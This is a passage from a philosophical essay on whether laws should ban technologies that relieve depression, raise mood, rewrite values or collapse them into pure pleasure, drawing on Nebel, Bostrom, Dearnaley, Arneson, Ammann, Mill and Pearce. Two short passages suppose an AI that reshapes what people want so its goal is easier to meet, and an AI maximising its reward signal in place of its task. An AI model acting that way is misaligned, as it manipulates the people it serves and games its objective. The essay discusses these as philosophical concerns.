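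Nebel compares this with two other kinds of conservatism. Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve the valuable things we ourselves value. That gives Ana a strong reason to protect her bond with her brother, but gives little or none to a legislator who has never met them. Nebel's own proposal rests on concern for the good of beings whose lives can go well or badly, so it applies to Ana but not to her taste in fiction. We would have reason to preserve Ana, but would still have to ask which of her values it is good for her to keep.

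Cohen's examples may also be explainable without a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of them by treating a thing's history as part of its value. Ana's bond with her brother has a forty-year history that no new attachment could match. But if history is one good among others, enough suffering could outweigh it.

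Of these views, Cohen's could most easily support a ban, because the value he wants to protect doesn't depend on what the owner wants. Planning laws already stop people from demolishing fine old houses they own. But Ana's case is different because she suffers while her values are preserved, and a house can't suffer.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar appeals to human standards instead. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond those humans have now. He thinks what is good for members of one species may not be good for members of another. Posthumans might therefore be right to enjoy their lives, while we would still be right not to become like them. Change 4 gives Ana no new abilities, so it isn't enhancement in his sense, but his reasoning applies to it. Collapsed patients may be content by their own standards without that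 being a reason for her to join them. Change 1 would only bring her up to an ordinary human level, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to stop a hermit who already cares only for contemplation and wants change 3 to make sure of it, because he would lose very little by his own standards.

### When people can set their own moods

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people might lose even if all this technology worked perfectly. He imagines a world in which machines do all the necessary work and people can set their own mental states. Much of what we do for ourselves then becomes unnecessary too. Nobody needs to exercise to get fit, or go on holiday to feel rested, because a device will produce the same result. Nobody needs to feel bored either, but Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. Someone who spent a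 century watching paint dry, fascinated throughout, would never have felt bored, but we might still think his life was boring.

Bostrom is fairly hopeful about such a world. People could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they invent for themselves, and ties to other people and their traditions. Golfers already invent a goal when they try to get the ball into the hole with clubs, since they could easily carry it there. After change 1 or change 2, Ana could have all of these goods, but after change 4 she would have only the pleasure.

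This technology might take something even from people who refuse it. If Ana could lift her mood by pressing a button, she would no longer need her walk by the river for that, even if she never pressed it. A ban would make the walk necessary again. This is a reason for a rule that binds everybody, and it applies more to change 2 than to change 4. But it is not a strong reason, because it would also have justified banning the washing machine, and because a ban would make some people put up with misery so that other people's walks have a purpose.

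### Small steps to somewhere nobody wanted

Dearnaley worries more about a long series of choices than about any one of them. Human values, he says, have a cultural part that keeps changing and a genetic part that hardly changes, which pulls people back when fashion takes them too far. Genetic engineering and brain implants could remove this restraint. In one of his examples, a society decides that everyone should love blue cheese, and people edit their own genes so that they love it and pass the taste on to their children. The next fashion might change something more important, such as how much people care about strangers. A majority might support each change after careful thought, yet people could end up with values that nobody at the start would have accepted, even on reflection. Dearnaley guesses that the chance of something like this is about 50 per cent.

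A simple model shows how it could happen. If each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's values and replaces the rest, the share of the original values that survives after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ:

$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

In the model, parents and children always agree about nearly everything, so no one ever feels the need to object. But after 14 generations less than half of the original values are left, and after 50 only about 8 per cent. The model assumes that all values are equally easy to lose and that lost ones never return. If a core of values resisted change, the share left could not fall below that core.

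An AI could speed up the drift and give it a direction. Suppose its goal is to satisfy human values, whatever those turn out to be. Preserving that goal would not protect people's values, because the AI can change what people want without changing its own goal. Dearnaley compares it to a person who always wants to wear the latest fashions and so keeps buying new clothes. The AI could meet its goal more easily if people wanted something clear and simple that took few resources to supply, and his example is wireheading. It would then be doing to us what the hedonistic chess agent does to itself. We could instead have it judge the future by today's values, but it might then keep enforcing them after people had found good reasons to change them.

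One commenter objected that an AI intelligent enough to look after humanity would surely foresee the problem and do something about it. Dearnaley replied that an AI devoted to the people alive at the time would have no reason to put their ancestors' wishes first. Another commenter expected values to stop changing once people had resolved the contradictions in them, but Dearnaley pointed out that skirts get longer and shorter without anyone discovering a contradiction. A third thought that a well-designed AI would know how poorly people understand their own wants, and so wouldn't simply do whatever they asked. This seems the most promising answer, but the AI would need another way to find out what people really want, which brings back all the difficulties about idealised selves.

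If Dearnaley is right, his argument supports a rule for everybody much better than it supports any one person's refusal to change. Each step looks fine to the people who take it, so they have no reason to refuse, and one person's refusal would hardly affect the outcome. The rule would need to cover changes that parents pass on to their children or that whole populations adopt together. It wouldn't need to cover Ana's treatment unless her choice led many other people to do the same.

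Even for whole populations, it is not obvious that an earlier generation's disapproval should count for much. The Roman economy depended on slavery, and many Romans would have found our values appalling. Dearnaley doesn't want to lock in today's values permanently, but he has trouble finding anything better to preserve. The values of prehistoric hunter-gatherers would leave out everything people have learned since. Those of the late 2020s would favour whoever happened to be alive then, many of whom had never thought about brain implants.

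### Why not change the values instead?

All these arguments rest on the premise that getting what you want is better than no longer wanting it. The strongest case against them starts by denying this. Suppose Ana has ten desires, four of which are satisfied. The clinic could satisfy the other six or delete them, and either way she would have no unsatisfied desires.

Deleting a desire is sometimes plainly sensible. Nebel mentions Martha Nussbaum's example of a short child who wants to be the best basketball player in the world and would do well to want something else. Dearnaley would happily give up thirst if he could do so without dying. He enjoys a drink when he is thirsty, but he wouldn't miss that pleasure.

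Ana's concern for her brother differs from thirst, because if he fell ill, deleting her wish for him to get better would leave him just as ill. Nebel also discusses Amartya Sen's example of a housewife who has adapted to her husband's control. In the extreme case, she may come to prefer it and so have what she wants, but it would be monstrous to tell her that this is as good as being free. As Nebel says, having a preference may be good for someone even if what she prefers isn't. Deleting a desire is as good as satisfying it only if all that matters is the discomfort of not having what you want. A hedonist would say this is true of every desire, including Ana's wish for her brother to get better.

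The other half of the case against keeping present values is that they are an accident. Evolution gave people boredom and family affection because these helped their ancestors reproduce, and culture added the rest, also by chance. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared human values to the scoring system of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which had 8,000 parts. Engineers could discard them all and work them out again, as long as they remembered that the aim was to win at chess. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had loved those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster, whatever its engineers wanted. Yudkowsky agrees that our values are a product of evolution. He doesn't find this embarrassing, because any standard we used to improve them would also have to come from us.

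Nebel's discussion of traffic helps to show that a practice should be judged by whether people have a good reason for it now, even if it began by accident. Suppose a country first chose to drive on the left by tossing a coin. That wouldn't make it a mistake to drive on the left today. But if a genie offered to switch everybody to the right without any drawback or risk, tradition alone would seem a weak reason to refuse.

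Ana may love her brother because of how evolution shaped human families, but she can also say what she loves about him. If she collapsed her values, her devotion to pleasure would be just as accidental, since it would depend on how a technician set the controls, and the only reason for it would be that it felt good. She can reasonably decide that feeling good isn't enough for her. A legislature that wanted to overrule a patient who thinks it is enough would have to show that he was wrong or that his choice would hurt someone else.

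## When does preventing a change harm the person prevented?

A legislature that overruled a patient could still deny harming him, since a ban leaves him as he was. Opponents of a ban therefore need an account of harm on which a person can be harmed without being changed.

### Three accounts of harm

On the counterfactual account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for her, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone. A rival account compares the person with how she was before the event. Rabenberg, in a paper also called *Harm*, notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this in 1990 and later rejected it. Rabenberg also describes Seana Shiffrin's view, which involves no comparison and defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with the person's will. According to Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, people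 suffer harm either by losing well-being, compared with an earlier time, or by being in a state of ill-being.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ana's welfare is −8 while she is depressed and would be +5 after change 1, where anything below zero is bad in itself. On the counterfactual account, a ban on change 1 harms her because it leaves her 13 points worse off than she would have been. On the account that compares her with how she was before, the ban does not harm her, because she was already at −8. On the third account, she is in a harmful condition because her welfare is below zero, whatever put her there.

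The table applies all three accounts to a patient who wants the change and could get it if it were legal. In the first row, she has no other way to get relief. In the other rows, change 1 is legal, and she has already had it if she needed it.

| Ban on | Worse off than without the ban? | Worse off than before? | In a state bad in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relief of suffering | Yes, by a great deal | No | Yes, she is still severely depressed |
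| 2. Higher baseline mood | Probably, by a little | No | No, if an ordinary mood is good enough |
| 3. New values | Depends on which values measure her life | No | Only if she can't bear the values she has |
| 4. Value collapse | Depends on what welfare is | No | No |

If we judge harm by comparing people with their own past, a ban never counts as a harm, because it leaves them where they are. By the same standard, parents who kept their daughter from ever learning to read would not harm her, which is hard to accept. Unruh thinks we can answer apparent counterexamples to this account by separating harm, which is a condition, from harming, which is an act. On the hybrid view, Ana's depression is certainly a harm, and the remaining dispute is over whether the legislature inflicts it.

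The counterfactual account has trouble with duplicate causes. If a statute and the medical council both forbid change 1, Ana would be no better off if only one of the rules were removed, so the account implies that neither rule harms her. It seems fairer to judge the two rules together, since she would be well if both were removed.

The account also implies that a ban harms only people who would have used the freedom it removes. Ana doesn't want to collapse her values as long as she can get relief, so a ban on only change 4 does not harm her.

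### What counts as being better off?

Hedonists measure a person's welfare by her pleasure and pain. Desire theorists measure it by whether she gets what she wants. Objective theorists also count things such as friendship and knowledge, which they consider good for her even if she doesn't want them. The next table gives invented scores for Ana's life under each theory, with two versions of the desire theory. The last two columns show how much worse off a ban on collapse would leave her if she would otherwise have gone ahead. A negative number means the ban leaves her better off.

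| Measure of welfare | Depressed | Relieved | Collapsed | Cost of ban if relief is legal | Cost if relief is banned too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | −8 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Desires she has at the time | −4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Desires she has now | −4 | 6 | −1 | −7 | 3 |
| Objective goods | −5 | 7 | −2 | −9 | 3 |

If relief is legal, the theories differ on whether the ban harms her. If the legislature bans relief as well, they all imply that she is harmed, because on these numbers her depression is worse than a life of only pleasure. The answer in the third row would be different for a woman who dreaded losing her brother more than she dreaded her depression.

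The second and third rows differ only in whose desires are used as the measure. Some desire theorists might try to avoid the second row's result by requiring a person's new desires to be a coherent extension of her old ones. *The Desire Machine* points out that this would show at most that she ought not to make the change. She would still be better off making it, since more of her desires would be satisfied. On this view, a ban could harm Ana by stopping her from doing something irrational.

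*Hidden Desires* discusses a milder case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can sit the last of the tests, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to be a pilot on Earth. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* observes that if she would be equally satisfied in both lives, and her reasons depend only on how much welfare each life would give her, she has as much reason to take the pill as to go into space. This need not follow if what is good for her is what she would want now if she clearly understood all the consequences.

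If Faith passes the tests, a ban on the pill doesn't make her worse off, even by the first way of reckoning. If she fails, the ban leaves her flying the same aircraft and longing for something she can't have. A ban on change 3 could likewise leave a man longing for the life he wanted after he has lost his only chance at it.

### Arneson's pill

In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would change much more than Faith's pill would. He supposes that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these desires without side effects. He would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would be more satisfied over his lifetime. If welfare consists only of satisfaction, he would be better off taking the pill, and a law against it would harm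 him if he would otherwise have taken it.

John Rawls thought a theory with this result treats people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a higher overall score. Arneson writes that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. If that is right, and the two lives can't be ranked, then the friend's welfare gives us no reason to ban the pill or to supply it.

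On another view, satisfying the preferences people already have benefits them, but creating new preferences and satisfying those does not. If Arneson refuses the pill, the man who would have loved the sermons never exists, so nobody has missed out on them. A ban on change 3 or change 4 would then harm only someone whose present preferences favour the change. It would harm the hermit who wants to secure his love of contemplation, but not Ana, as long as she can have change 1.

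This fits most people's reaction to the pill, but it is too strict as a general theory. A boy who doesn't care for music may come to love it through a good teacher, and it would be odd to say she had done him no good. An objective theory can explain the difference, because music is worth loving and mindless work probably isn't. But a legislature that relied on such a theory would have to judge which tastes are worth having.

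### Do Ana's old values still count after she loses them?

Suppose Ana has had change 3 and her last translation then wins a prize. A month earlier she would have been delighted, but now she doesn't care. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) addresses the general problem of people who get what they wanted after they have stopped wanting it. If her old desire still counts, the prize is good for her, and neglecting her brother may be bad for her.

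Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) examines this question through dementia. In one case, Ms Bell, who used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family, happily gives them away to neighbours. Under what he calls the Presentist Model, her former wish is irrelevant to her good because she can no longer take an interest in it. Under the Status Model, which he finds in the work of Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, only her present outlook counts while she still has attitudes of the right kind, and her former values count once she has lost those attitudes. Dworkin requires a view of one's life as a whole, while Jaworska requires only the capacity to care about things.

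Franklin-Hall thinks both models are too sweeping and proposes considering each value separately. We normally follow a person's current values because she has revised her earlier ones. Even if she let an old ideal fade without thinking about it, we can ask her why she gave it up. But if she can no longer understand what she used to value, she hasn't revised that value, and it remains hers. Ms Bell may therefore have an interest both in keeping the heirlooms and in the pleasure of giving.

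On this view, change 3 would probably cancel Ana's old values, even though a technician made the change. Franklin-Hall compares dementia with the kind of amnesia seen in films, in which a woman forgets her whole past but can still reason. Her former values don't bind her, because she can reconsider the reasons for them once somebody tells her what they were. A contemplative Ana who could still see what people find in novels would be in a similar position.

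Collapse is more like dementia. If Ana could no longer understand why a brother matters, her concern for him would still count as one of her interests, and she would be failing to serve it. By this reasoning, the third row of the welfare table is closer to the truth than the second, and a ban on change 4 protects something that would still be good for her if she stopped caring about it.

However, Ana would be choosing the change, unlike someone with a disease. If she decided after careful thought that it was time to stop caring, her last considered view would favour collapse. Franklin-Hall allows for this by accepting that some people want to be treated according to whatever they care about after they become impaired, and that this wish can outlast the impairment. His theory therefore gives more protection to someone whose values collapse by accident than to someone who chooses collapse after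 long thought.

Dworkin holds that nothing makes a person's life better in itself unless she endorses its value at some level. This may weaken a defense of a ban that appeals to objective goods. If a man has never seen the point of friends, a law that keeps him capable of friendship may preserve very little of value for him.

### Taking a benefit away and failing to provide it

A defender of the ban might grant that Ana would be better off with change 1 but reply that the legislature has only failed to help her, not harmed her. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes failures to benefit as one of the most serious challenges to the counterfactual account. In the usual example, from Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply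 that Batman harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible.

Hanna accepts the implication if Batman really would have handed the clubs over. The Joker harms Robin by stopping him from getting something good, though only slightly if the present is trivial. The Joker does this by changing Batman's mind, and since his action and Batman's change of mind have exactly the same effect on Robin, it would be arbitrary to call only one of them harmful. The stakes are higher in Hanna's case of stolen medicine, in which a thief takes the drug you are bringing to a dying woman who needs it. The thief harms her, although he has only prevented a benefit.

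Hanna discusses Justin Klocksiem's suggestion that we distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them by asking how close the better outcome was. We tend to regard an intervention as a harm if it was needed to stop that outcome, but we tend to see only a failure to benefit if somebody would have had to intervene to bring it about.

By this test, much depends on whether the law blocks a treatment or only fails to provide it. If Ana has an appointment on Tuesday, the money to pay for it and a willing surgeon, a ban that closes the clinic on Monday harms her. If nobody has built the clinic and the legislature votes against funding one, it has declined to help her. A doctor who won't turn up a patient's current, as in Tübingen, is somewhere in between, because the patient can look for another doctor but can't adjust the device himself. And if Ana could buy a headset and relieve her own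 depression at home, she would only be asking others to leave her alone.

*Harming as making worse off* proposes that an event harms a person only if it makes her have the level of well-being she has, as opposed to merely allowing it. A ban on change 1 resembles barring the door of a burning house, which prevents the people inside from saving themselves, whereas a passer-by who is afraid to go in only allows them to suffocate. The legislature could claim that the depression makes Ana miserable and the ban merely allows it to go on, but a man barring the door could say much the same about the smoke.

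### Ammann's argument from freedom

In 2023 the researcher Nora Ammann argued that it can be a moral harm to obstruct legitimate changes in a person's values. A change is legitimate, roughly, if the person's own capacity for self-direction brings it about and the change leaves that capacity intact. Her main example is Callard's aspirants, who work at coming to value something. Her argument relies on freedom rather than any measure of welfare. Her essay is about the effects of AI on people's values, but the argument applies to any institution.

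She asks us to imagine a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change their values. Most of us would call it authoritarian, and she says it denies two freedoms. One is freedom from arbitrary power, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls republican freedom. The other is self-determination, which Charles Taylor describes as the extent to which a person has shaped her own life.

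She then argues that people who thought it over would endorse these freedoms for everyone. Kant says we should treat others as we would want everyone to be treated, so a woman who wants to be free to revise her own values should want the same for her neighbour. Rawls asks what rules we would choose if we didn't know what our position in society would be, and we would presumably protect this freedom in case we needed it. Mill points out how often people have been wrong about what is valuable, which is a reason to keep the ability to change our minds.

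The argument is strong against banning a pursuit that changes people gradually. It also counts against a ban on change 1, since a woman too depressed to read is unable to aspire to anything, and relief would restore much of her ability to direct her own life. It applies less clearly to change 3, which isn't aspiration, although Ana could still reflect and revise her values afterwards.

Ammann's definition excludes collapse, because it destroys the capacity for self-direction. Someone might still try to use her supporting arguments to defend a right to collapse, but they give mixed results:

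- A ban that a parliament debated, passed and could repeal need not be arbitrary, so republican freedom is no objection to it as such. It would be one if officials could grant exemptions to whomever they liked.
- A person can consistently want everybody to have the option of collapse, just as she can want everybody to have the option of refusing food. Kant's test, as Ammann uses it, therefore doesn't rule out a right to collapse.
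- Behind Rawls's veil, you might turn out to be a woman whom no other treatment can help, or a man who would collapse his values after a bad week. Which law you preferred would depend on how likely and how bad you thought each position was.
- Mill's argument favours the ban. If people are often wrong about what is valuable, they have reason to avoid a change after which they could never find out.

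Ammann also thinks people can lose the ability to revise their values even when nothing is banned. She builds on Nguyen's account of metrics and adds that imperfect creatures rely on noticing and repairing their mistakes, and that narrow attention makes this harder. This suggests that the law itself could do harm by narrowing attention. If a statute allowed mood treatment up to 7 on a ten-point scale, patients and doctors might come to treat 7 as the definition of a good life and stop asking what the scale left out.

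One commenter objected that our basic values, the things we value for their own sake, should never change. Dearnaley encountered the same objection. On this view, if someone's opinion about how to organise society ought to change over time, her basic value is some principle about how such opinions should develop. If the commenter is right, a law that stopped basic values from changing would protect people, but one that stopped people from discovering which of their values are basic would still harm them.

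Ammann discussed a similar objection in an earlier essay. If a man learns to love poetry, someone can always claim that he valued pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. But the same claim could be made about any change, so it doesn't show whether this one was real. She also argues that people keep meeting situations they had never imagined, and can hardly have had values about them in advance.

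The commenter's view also has different implications for collapse depending on what a person values for its own sake. It implies that Ana's values shouldn't be collapsed if she loves her brother for his own sake. But for a man who values only pleasure, friends and work are just means to it, so collapse would remove the means and leave his one basic value perfectly satisfied.

### Aims, means and Mill's slave

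Philosophers call a law paternalistic when it restricts someone against his will for his own good. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe 2023) reviews the standard distinction between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist overrides a person's chosen means because they are likely to defeat his own ends, as when a law makes a driver who cares about safety wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist overrides the ends themselves. Weak paternalism is easier to justify because it leaves people's ends alone.

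A ban on change 1 can be weak paternalism only if the treatment doesn't work or has dangers that would defeat Ana's purpose. She wants to be well, and the legislature doesn't object to that. If the treatment is safe and effective, the legislature can't justify the ban as serving her aims and needs some other reason for it.

A woman might ask for change 4 because she wrongly believes that nothing milder will stop her pain. She is like the man in Mill's example who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill would let a bystander seize him if there were no time for a warning, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The clinic has time to warn her, so it can tell her about change 1. Another applicant might know all the facts and want nothing except pleasure, so stopping him would override his aims.

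Ben-Moshe thinks the usual distinction overlooks that a person's current aims may conflict with aims that are more deeply his own. In one case, Mr R., a 42-year-old rider, breaks his neck in a fall. He will be paralysed and need a ventilator for life, and a few days later he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who refused his request would be appealing to Mr R.'s own values, which Ben-Moshe calls internal paternalism. This differs from the case of a doctor who gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false, since that doctor would be relying on other people's values.

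Internal paternalism is easier to defend, particularly if the patient could come to agree by thinking it through. But the doctors have to know him well and keep talking to him. If Mr R. has had time to absorb what happened and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe says the doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. A general ban doesn't allow for that concession, because legislators don't know the people it covers. It applies both to the man who has just lost his wife and to the man who has wanted the same thing for thirty years.

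Mill opposed nearly all paternalism towards competent adults, but he made an exception that is relevant to the collapse of values. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery should be void. We normally leave people alone out of respect for their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is at least tolerable to them. Mill says the principle of freedom cannot require that a man should be "free not to be free", because by selling himself he gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.

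Mill's reasoning about slavery applies even more strongly to collapse. A slave can still want to escape, and may succeed, but a collapsed patient has no such wish, so her staying is not evidence that the life suits her. Someone who wireheads for an hour every Sunday and goes to work on Monday does give that evidence each week, so Mill's exception doesn't apply to him.

It is less clear that Mill's exception justifies a ban. He wanted the law to refuse to enforce a contract selling oneself into slavery, which leaves the person free to walk away. Refusing to enforce a contract with the clinic would not help a patient whose values had collapsed, because they would not want to leave, so the law would have to forbid the operation. The exception also concerns only freedom. It shows that a ban on collapse need not violate the principle that protects other choices, but the ban might still make someone's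 life worse, since collapse, if it works, makes the patient happy, while slavery usually makes the slave miserable.

### Harming people and wronging them

Hanna warns that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong. A woman who kills an attacker in self-defence harms him gravely, though she may have done nothing wrong. A person can also wrong someone without harming him, for instance by reading his diary and never mentioning it. So even when a ban harms a patient, we have to ask whether she has a legitimate complaint.

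Ana has a complaint against a ban on change 1 if the treatment is safe. The ban leaves her much worse off on every theory of welfare in the table and obstructs an aim nobody disputes. Only a serious threat to other people could outweigh that complaint. A ban on change 2 does less harm, but it also wrongs the patient if its only purpose is her own good, because she can judge the result for herself and go back if she dislikes it.

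With change 3, the complaint depends on who wants the new values. The hermit can explain his reasons and could still revise his views later, so a ban wrongs him unless Mill's reasons for caution apply to him as well. But if an employer offers a warehouse worker a bonus to start loving night shifts, a ban may protect the worker from the arbitrary power that worries Ammann.

A ban on change 4 wrongs people if the legislature has banned relief as well, because it then closes every way out of a miserable life. If relief is legal, the people it harms are mainly convinced hedonists, who have thought about collapse and want pleasure and nothing else. Judged by their present values, each of them loses 5 points in the earlier table, the gap between relief and collapse. An applicant with Ana's values who would have collapsed in despair is better off by 7. Suppose that a hundred people apply, the clinic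 can't tell the two kinds apart, and *h* of them are convinced hedonists. The ban does more good than harm if

$$7(100-h) > 5h, \qquad \text{that is, if } h < 58.3$$

With thirty hedonists, the ban does 490 points of good and 150 of harm. It could well be justified, but it would still leave each of the thirty 5 points worse off. If the clinic could reliably identify them, the ban's net benefit would no longer be a reason to refuse them, and the legislature would have to rely on Mill's exception or on the chance that the hedonists are mistaken about what is good for them.

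A government may be right to take a man's house to build a railway, but it owes him the price of the house. Similarly, a legislature that forbids collapse to protect other people owes something to the hedonists the ban harms. It could start by allowing them change 2, with their mood set as high as possible while they still care about something else.

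## Does suffering make a ban harder to defend?

Since 1995, the British philosopher David Pearce has proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in people and animals, which he calls the abolitionist project. His proposal is close to setting everyone's mood as high as possible while they still care about other things. People would still have better and worse days, but even the worst would feel good. If he is right that this is possible, nobody would need to collapse their values to escape misery, and a ban on collapse would be much easier to defend.

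### Raising the whole range

Pearce doubts that improving the world can end suffering. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* connects this with John Stuart Mill, who asked himself as a young man whether he would be happy if all his reforms succeeded, and realised that he would not. Pearce thinks Mill was right, because people drift back to a partly inherited level of happiness after good or bad luck. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* distinguishes this drift, the treadmill, from the level people return to, the set point. Pearce would keep the treadmill and raise the set point.

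In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) uses twin studies to attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the differences in people's long-term well-being to their genes. Better circumstances could still make everybody happier. Genes also explain most differences in height within rich countries, yet average height rose a great deal when children ate better. Pearce is more convincing when he points to people who are already nearly always happy. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of two of his talks, describes these "hyperthymic" people as energetic, productive and responsive to what happens to them, unlike people in a manic state.

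He argues that feelings guide behaviour through differences, not absolute levels. A woman who feels wonderful, but slightly less so when her hand is on a hot stove, still has a reason to move it. The table illustrates this with invented scores, *w*, for an ordinary woman's experiences. One treatment adds 12 points to every score. Another compresses the original scale of −10 to 10 to a range of 2 to 10. Wireheading gives her 10 whatever happens.

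| Experience | Today (*w*) | Shifted (*w* + 12) | Squeezed (6 + 0.4*w*) | Wireheaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning her hand | −8 | 4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Quarrelling with her brother | −3 | 9 | 4.8 | 10 |
| An ordinary Tuesday | 1 | 13 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Finishing a translation | 6 | 18 | 8.4 | 10 |

Shifting and squeezing both keep her experiences in the same order, while wireheading destroys that order. But squeezing can change what she does. Suppose a job abroad would make her 4 points happier and her brother 6 points less happy, and she counts his points at half. Today she would take the job, because 4 − 3 = 1. Squeezing would reduce her gain to 1.6 points, and 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, so she would stay. Shifting everything up by 12 points wouldn't affect her decision. So even a treatment that keeps all her tastes in the same order might change how much other people matter to her, for better or worse.

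Pearce claims only that people could keep most of their preferences, so that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could go on doing so. He wants some preferences to change, and hopes for more empathy and less competition for status. In an interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he says a higher mood needn't change people's values, then admits that this is the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience, and that he expects life to change beyond recognition. His modest proposal amounts to changes 1 and 2 for everybody, while his ambitious one is closer to change 3. Only the modest proposal supports the claim that suffering can end while people's values survive.

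Pearce's moral argument starts from what severe pain is like. A woman who has just shut her hand in a door has no patience with anyone who reminds her of the finer things in life. Her pain is urgent, and he sees no reason why pain should be less urgent when someone else feels it or when it happens at another time. He says that once biotechnology can prevent pain, people who choose not to prevent it are complicit. One could reply that pain can feel urgent to the person in it without outweighing everything else. Even if Pearce is right, relieving the pain would be enough to satisfy his argument.

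### What Pearce has against wireheading

Pearce says wireheading harms nobody else and banishes both physical and psychological pain, and he doesn't find it disgusting. He objects that a wirehead gets the same pleasure whatever happens and so can't respond intelligently to anything. Wireheads also don't want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them, and if everyone became one, human history would more or less stop. He allows that people might one day leave all unpleasant and routine work to machines and enjoy unvarying bliss. But he thinks it would be prudent to wait until we understand the consequences, because maximising happiness is less urgent than ending suffering.

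In his 2026 essay, Pearce also appeals to Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. He attributes the behaviour of Olds's rats to wanting, and says that raising people's mood would mean acting on liking instead. He concedes that increasing liking while abolishing wanting would be wireheading in the bad sense, because it would leave a contented creature with no motive to do anything. He offers drugs such as Ozempic as proof that medicine can separate the two, because they seem to reduce craving without dulling pleasure. He gives no references for this, and reducing wanting is not the same as increasing liking.

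Some critics compare Pearce's plan to an AI system that learns to maximise its reward signal instead of doing its task. Pearce replies that the AI's designers had a goal and used the reward as an imperfect measure of it, whereas nobody designed people, so there is no such goal for their pleasure to measure. But a man may want his mood to reflect how his marriage is going, even if nobody designed him. If the clinic kept him equally cheerful through a good marriage and a bad one, he would lose something he wanted.

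### Whose suffering would a narrow ban prolong?

If a gentler treatment can end someone's suffering, and the law allows it, a ban that covers only collapse doesn't prolong that suffering. This is a good answer to the charge that such a ban is cruel, but only for patients whom the gentler treatment helps. Suppose it works for 900 of every 1,000 people with severe depression. A ban on collapse would leave up to 100 people with no way to end their suffering, while a ban on directly altering mood by any method would leave all 1,000 in that position.

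A clinic might be able to supply constant pleasure before it can supply ordinary relief, because crude techniques often come first. Researchers could make rats press levers for electric current in 1954, but Mayberg's first patient didn't feel her depression lift until 2003. There could easily be decades when collapse is available and reliable relief is not, and even a narrow ban would then prolong some people's misery. Pearce puts the number of people with major depressive disorder at about 280 million, and says the best current treatments work for fewer than half of them.

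Even then, a legislature could ban value collapse without banning wireheading. A patient whom nothing else helped could have a few hours of induced pleasure a day and keep her values the rest of the time. HedWeb describes such stimulation as no less rewarding after two days than after two minutes, so she might not need ever larger doses. Her use might still get out of control, as the case of the woman who asked for limits on her stimulator suggests. But a legislature ought to consider this limited use before telling someone to put up with her depression.

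A ban also tends to prevent more than legislators intended, because doctors avoid treatments that come close to the ones they could go to prison for. If the statute forbids treatment after which a patient "cares about little else", a cautious psychiatrist may refuse to raise anybody's mood above average. Pearce complains that people hear any plan to end suffering as a plan for blissed-out rats. A legislature that made the same mistake would deny changes 1 and 2 to people who did not want change 4.

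### Jo Cameron

A 66-year-old Scottish woman needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that normally leaves patients in a lot of pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues investigated why in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (2019). Journalists later identified her as Jo Cameron, a retired teacher. She often noticed a burn only when she smelt her flesh burning. Arthritis had badly damaged her hip without hurting her, and surgeons replaced it when she was 65. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

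Habib and his colleagues traced Cameron's condition to two genetic differences, a common one and a very rare one, which together weaken an enzyme called FAAH. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron had 70 per cent more of it in her blood than the people they compared her with. Her son has only the rare difference and is partly insensitive to pain. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues copied the rare difference into human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half.

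Cameron's ordinary concerns seem to have survived, and her life does not resemble value collapse. She has a husband and two children, and has had a career. *A world without pain*, a post by patience_limited on the forum Tildes, quotes a New Yorker profile by Ariel Levy, according to which Cameron has never felt the extremes of rage, dread, grief, anxiety or fear. Yet she could always tell when other people were upset. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* quotes Levy's observation that when something bad happens, Cameron immediately looks for a way to improve matters and doesn't dwell on being unhappy.

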